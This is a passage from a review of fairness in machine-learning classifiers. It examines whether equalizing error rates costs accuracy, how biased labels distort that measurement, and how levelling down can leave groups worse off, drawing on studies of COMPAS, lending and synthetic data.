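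Several other results got worse, and much of this was due to two faults in measurement. The first was including very small groups. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these produced a gap of 100 points, which shrank to 30 when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people. The second was choosing thresholds on the training data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on those records are a poor guide to how it will score new people. On student grades, thresholds chosen on the training data widened the gap in selection rates from 24 points to 36, while thresholds chosen on held-out records nearly closed it.

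Narla's accuracy losses, which reach 16 points, are a poor measure of how much equal error rates reduce accuracy. The original models used the ordinary cut-off, while the new thresholds maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. When most people are positive, switching to balanced accuracy can lower ordinary accuracy a good deal even without a fairness condition. Narla acknowledges the problem but did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

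In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared fairness methods on artificial records that imitate four real or simulated datasets. The generator adds noise to guarantee differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's record can influence the output. Methods that adjust decisions after training generally gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy, and their results changed least as the amount of noise varied. The reductions approach stayed close to the unconstrained models in accuracy but closed less of the gap between groups. This could be due to unequal slack, since a method that closes less of the gap should also lose less accuracy.

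These three studies again use tabular data, and their thresholds depend on knowing each person's group. They strengthen the case for thresholds where the law allows them, but add little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by equalizing error rates with group-blind decisions.

### Whether biased labels create the trade-off

Some researchers argue that the loss of accuracy is partly or wholly an artifact of biased labels. Accuracy means agreement with the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, a fairer classifier will be counted as wrong when it correctly disagrees with them.

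An invented hiring example shows that this can happen. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. In both groups, half the applicants have strong test results and half have weak ones. Of those with strong results, 80 percent are qualified, compared with 20 percent of those with weak results. Past managers recorded every qualified member of group A correctly but recorded a random half of group B's qualified members as failures, so only 40 percent of B's applicants with strong results are recorded as qualified.

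| Rule | Error by the records | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants from A only | 22.5% | 35% |
| Accept strong applicants from both groups | 27.5% | 20% |

The first rule is the most accurate one by the records. The second is the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity, with a false negative rate of 20 percent in each group. It appears to cost 5 points of accuracy when it really gains 15. (A classifier that saw only the test results would accept the same people with no constraint at all.)

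According to Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, an experiment by Wick and colleagues also found that fairness and accuracy rose together when the test data had simulated fair labels. Leininger and colleagues offer a causal explanation. They imagine a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute affects neither the features nor the label, directly or indirectly. Base rates are then equal, and a model trained in that world satisfies equal selection rates, equalized odds and equal reliability of predictions. When they transformed simulated data and US mortgage records to approximate this world, tightening a fairness constraint did not reduce accuracy.

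The argument depends on the strong assumption that differences in base rates are, in the words of Leininger and colleagues, "entirely attributable to historical discrimination and biases" in data collection. Their fictitious world also removes both labeling errors and real differences caused by past discrimination. Correcting a label that wrongly records a qualified person as a failure makes predictions more accurate about the real world. A real difference in repayment that results from past discrimination is unjust, but a lender still loses money on unpaid loans, however well the classifier performs in the fictitious world.

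The trade-off can remain even when labels are correct and base rates are equal. Zafar and colleagues' synthetic datasets meet both conditions, because the researchers chose the labels and made half of each group positive. Equalizing error rates still lowered accuracy on the third dataset from 80 to 69 percent, because the features were less informative about one group. The fictitious world avoids the trade-off only because its features do not depend on the group.

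Biased labels also distort the measured gap, as in the earlier example of arrest records. Measured against the hiring records, the second rule has a false positive rate of 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, so it violates equalized odds even though it actually treats both groups equally well. The argument that the trade-off is an illusion is weakest where the label is hard to get wrong, such as whether police found a weapon on someone they searched.

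Even when equalizing error rates reduces accuracy, the loss can be small. On COMPAS, closing most of the gap in error rates has repeatedly lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point when decisions used the protected attribute and the false positive and false negative gaps favored opposite groups. Adjusting decision thresholds gave similar results on the income data. Accuracy falls much more when exact equality is required and one group is harder to classify, when decisions do not use the protected attribute but the useful features also reveal the group, or when several fairness conditions are imposed at once.

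### Who ends up with worse decisions

Even when average accuracy falls only slightly, some people may be worse off. A classifier can equalize error rates by making fewer mistakes about the group with the higher error rate, or by making more mistakes about everyone else. Philosophers call the second approach levelling down.

The 2019 article reports each group's error rates on the synthetic data before and after the constraint, so readers can check how accuracy changed. Half of each group is positive, so a group's overall error rate is the average of its false positive and false negative rates.

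| Dataset | Group A, before and after | Group B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First, false positives constrained | 20%, 19.5% | 9.5%, 17.5% |
| Second, both rates constrained | 21%, 24% | 21%, 23.5% |
| Third, both rates constrained | 28%, 41% | 10%, 43% |

Overall accuracy improved for almost no one. On the third dataset, the constrained classifier gave nearly everybody a positive prediction, with false positive rates of 80 and 85 percent, and was 58 percent accurate. The 2017 run on the same distributions was 69 percent accurate, so the solver probably found a worse solution this time. The classifier still satisfied the fairness condition fairly well, and it would have passed an audit that reported only the gaps in error rates between groups.

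Overall error can also hide gains. On the first dataset, group A's false positive rate fell from 25 to 15 percent, which is a large benefit to harmless members of A if a false positive means jail. But the classifier wrongly flagged more harmless members of B, whose false positive rate rose from 4 to 10 percent, and it missed more offenders in both groups, as false negative rates rose from 15 to about 25 percent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

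Cruz and Hardt prove that the same limit applies to group thresholds. If scores are calibrated within each group, one threshold minimizes every group's expected loss, so moving a group's threshold away from that value raises that group's expected loss, even when the adjustment is meant to help it. In the example with base rates of 60 and 40 percent, adjusting the threshold lowers the first group's false positive rate from 46 to 31 percent, but raises its false negative rate from 18 to 31 percent and its overall error from 29.5 to 30.9 percent.

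That proof measures losses by the decision-maker's standards, which the people affected may not share. A lower threshold helps loan applicants who would repay, even if it reduces the lender's profit. In Hardt and colleagues' lending example, equal opportunity makes it easier for such applicants from the badly predicted groups to borrow. Equalized odds has the stronger claim to treat groups alike, but it makes the lender more cautious, so creditworthy applicants of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

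Narla found a more extreme case on loans from the American company Lending Club. Before adjustment, boosted trees flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Thresholds chosen to equalize selection rates brought the ratio almost to 1, but they raised the share flagged in every quartile from under 4 percent to about 40 percent, although only 20 percent of borrowers defaulted. Some of the increase comes from the switch to balanced accuracy. Judged by the ratio alone, the adjustment would have looked like a success for poorer borrowers, even though many more of them were flagged.

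A decision-maker can forbid levelling down by giving up some accuracy. In the 2019 article, Zafar and colleagues tried this with selection rates on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, where the unconstrained classifier gave positive predictions to 6 percent of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25 percent of other clients. The ordinary constraint closed the gap purely by taking positive predictions away from the other clients, because that lost the least accuracy. When the researchers added a condition that none of those clients could lose a positive prediction, the new classifier gave more positive predictions to both groups but was less accurate at the same level of fairness.
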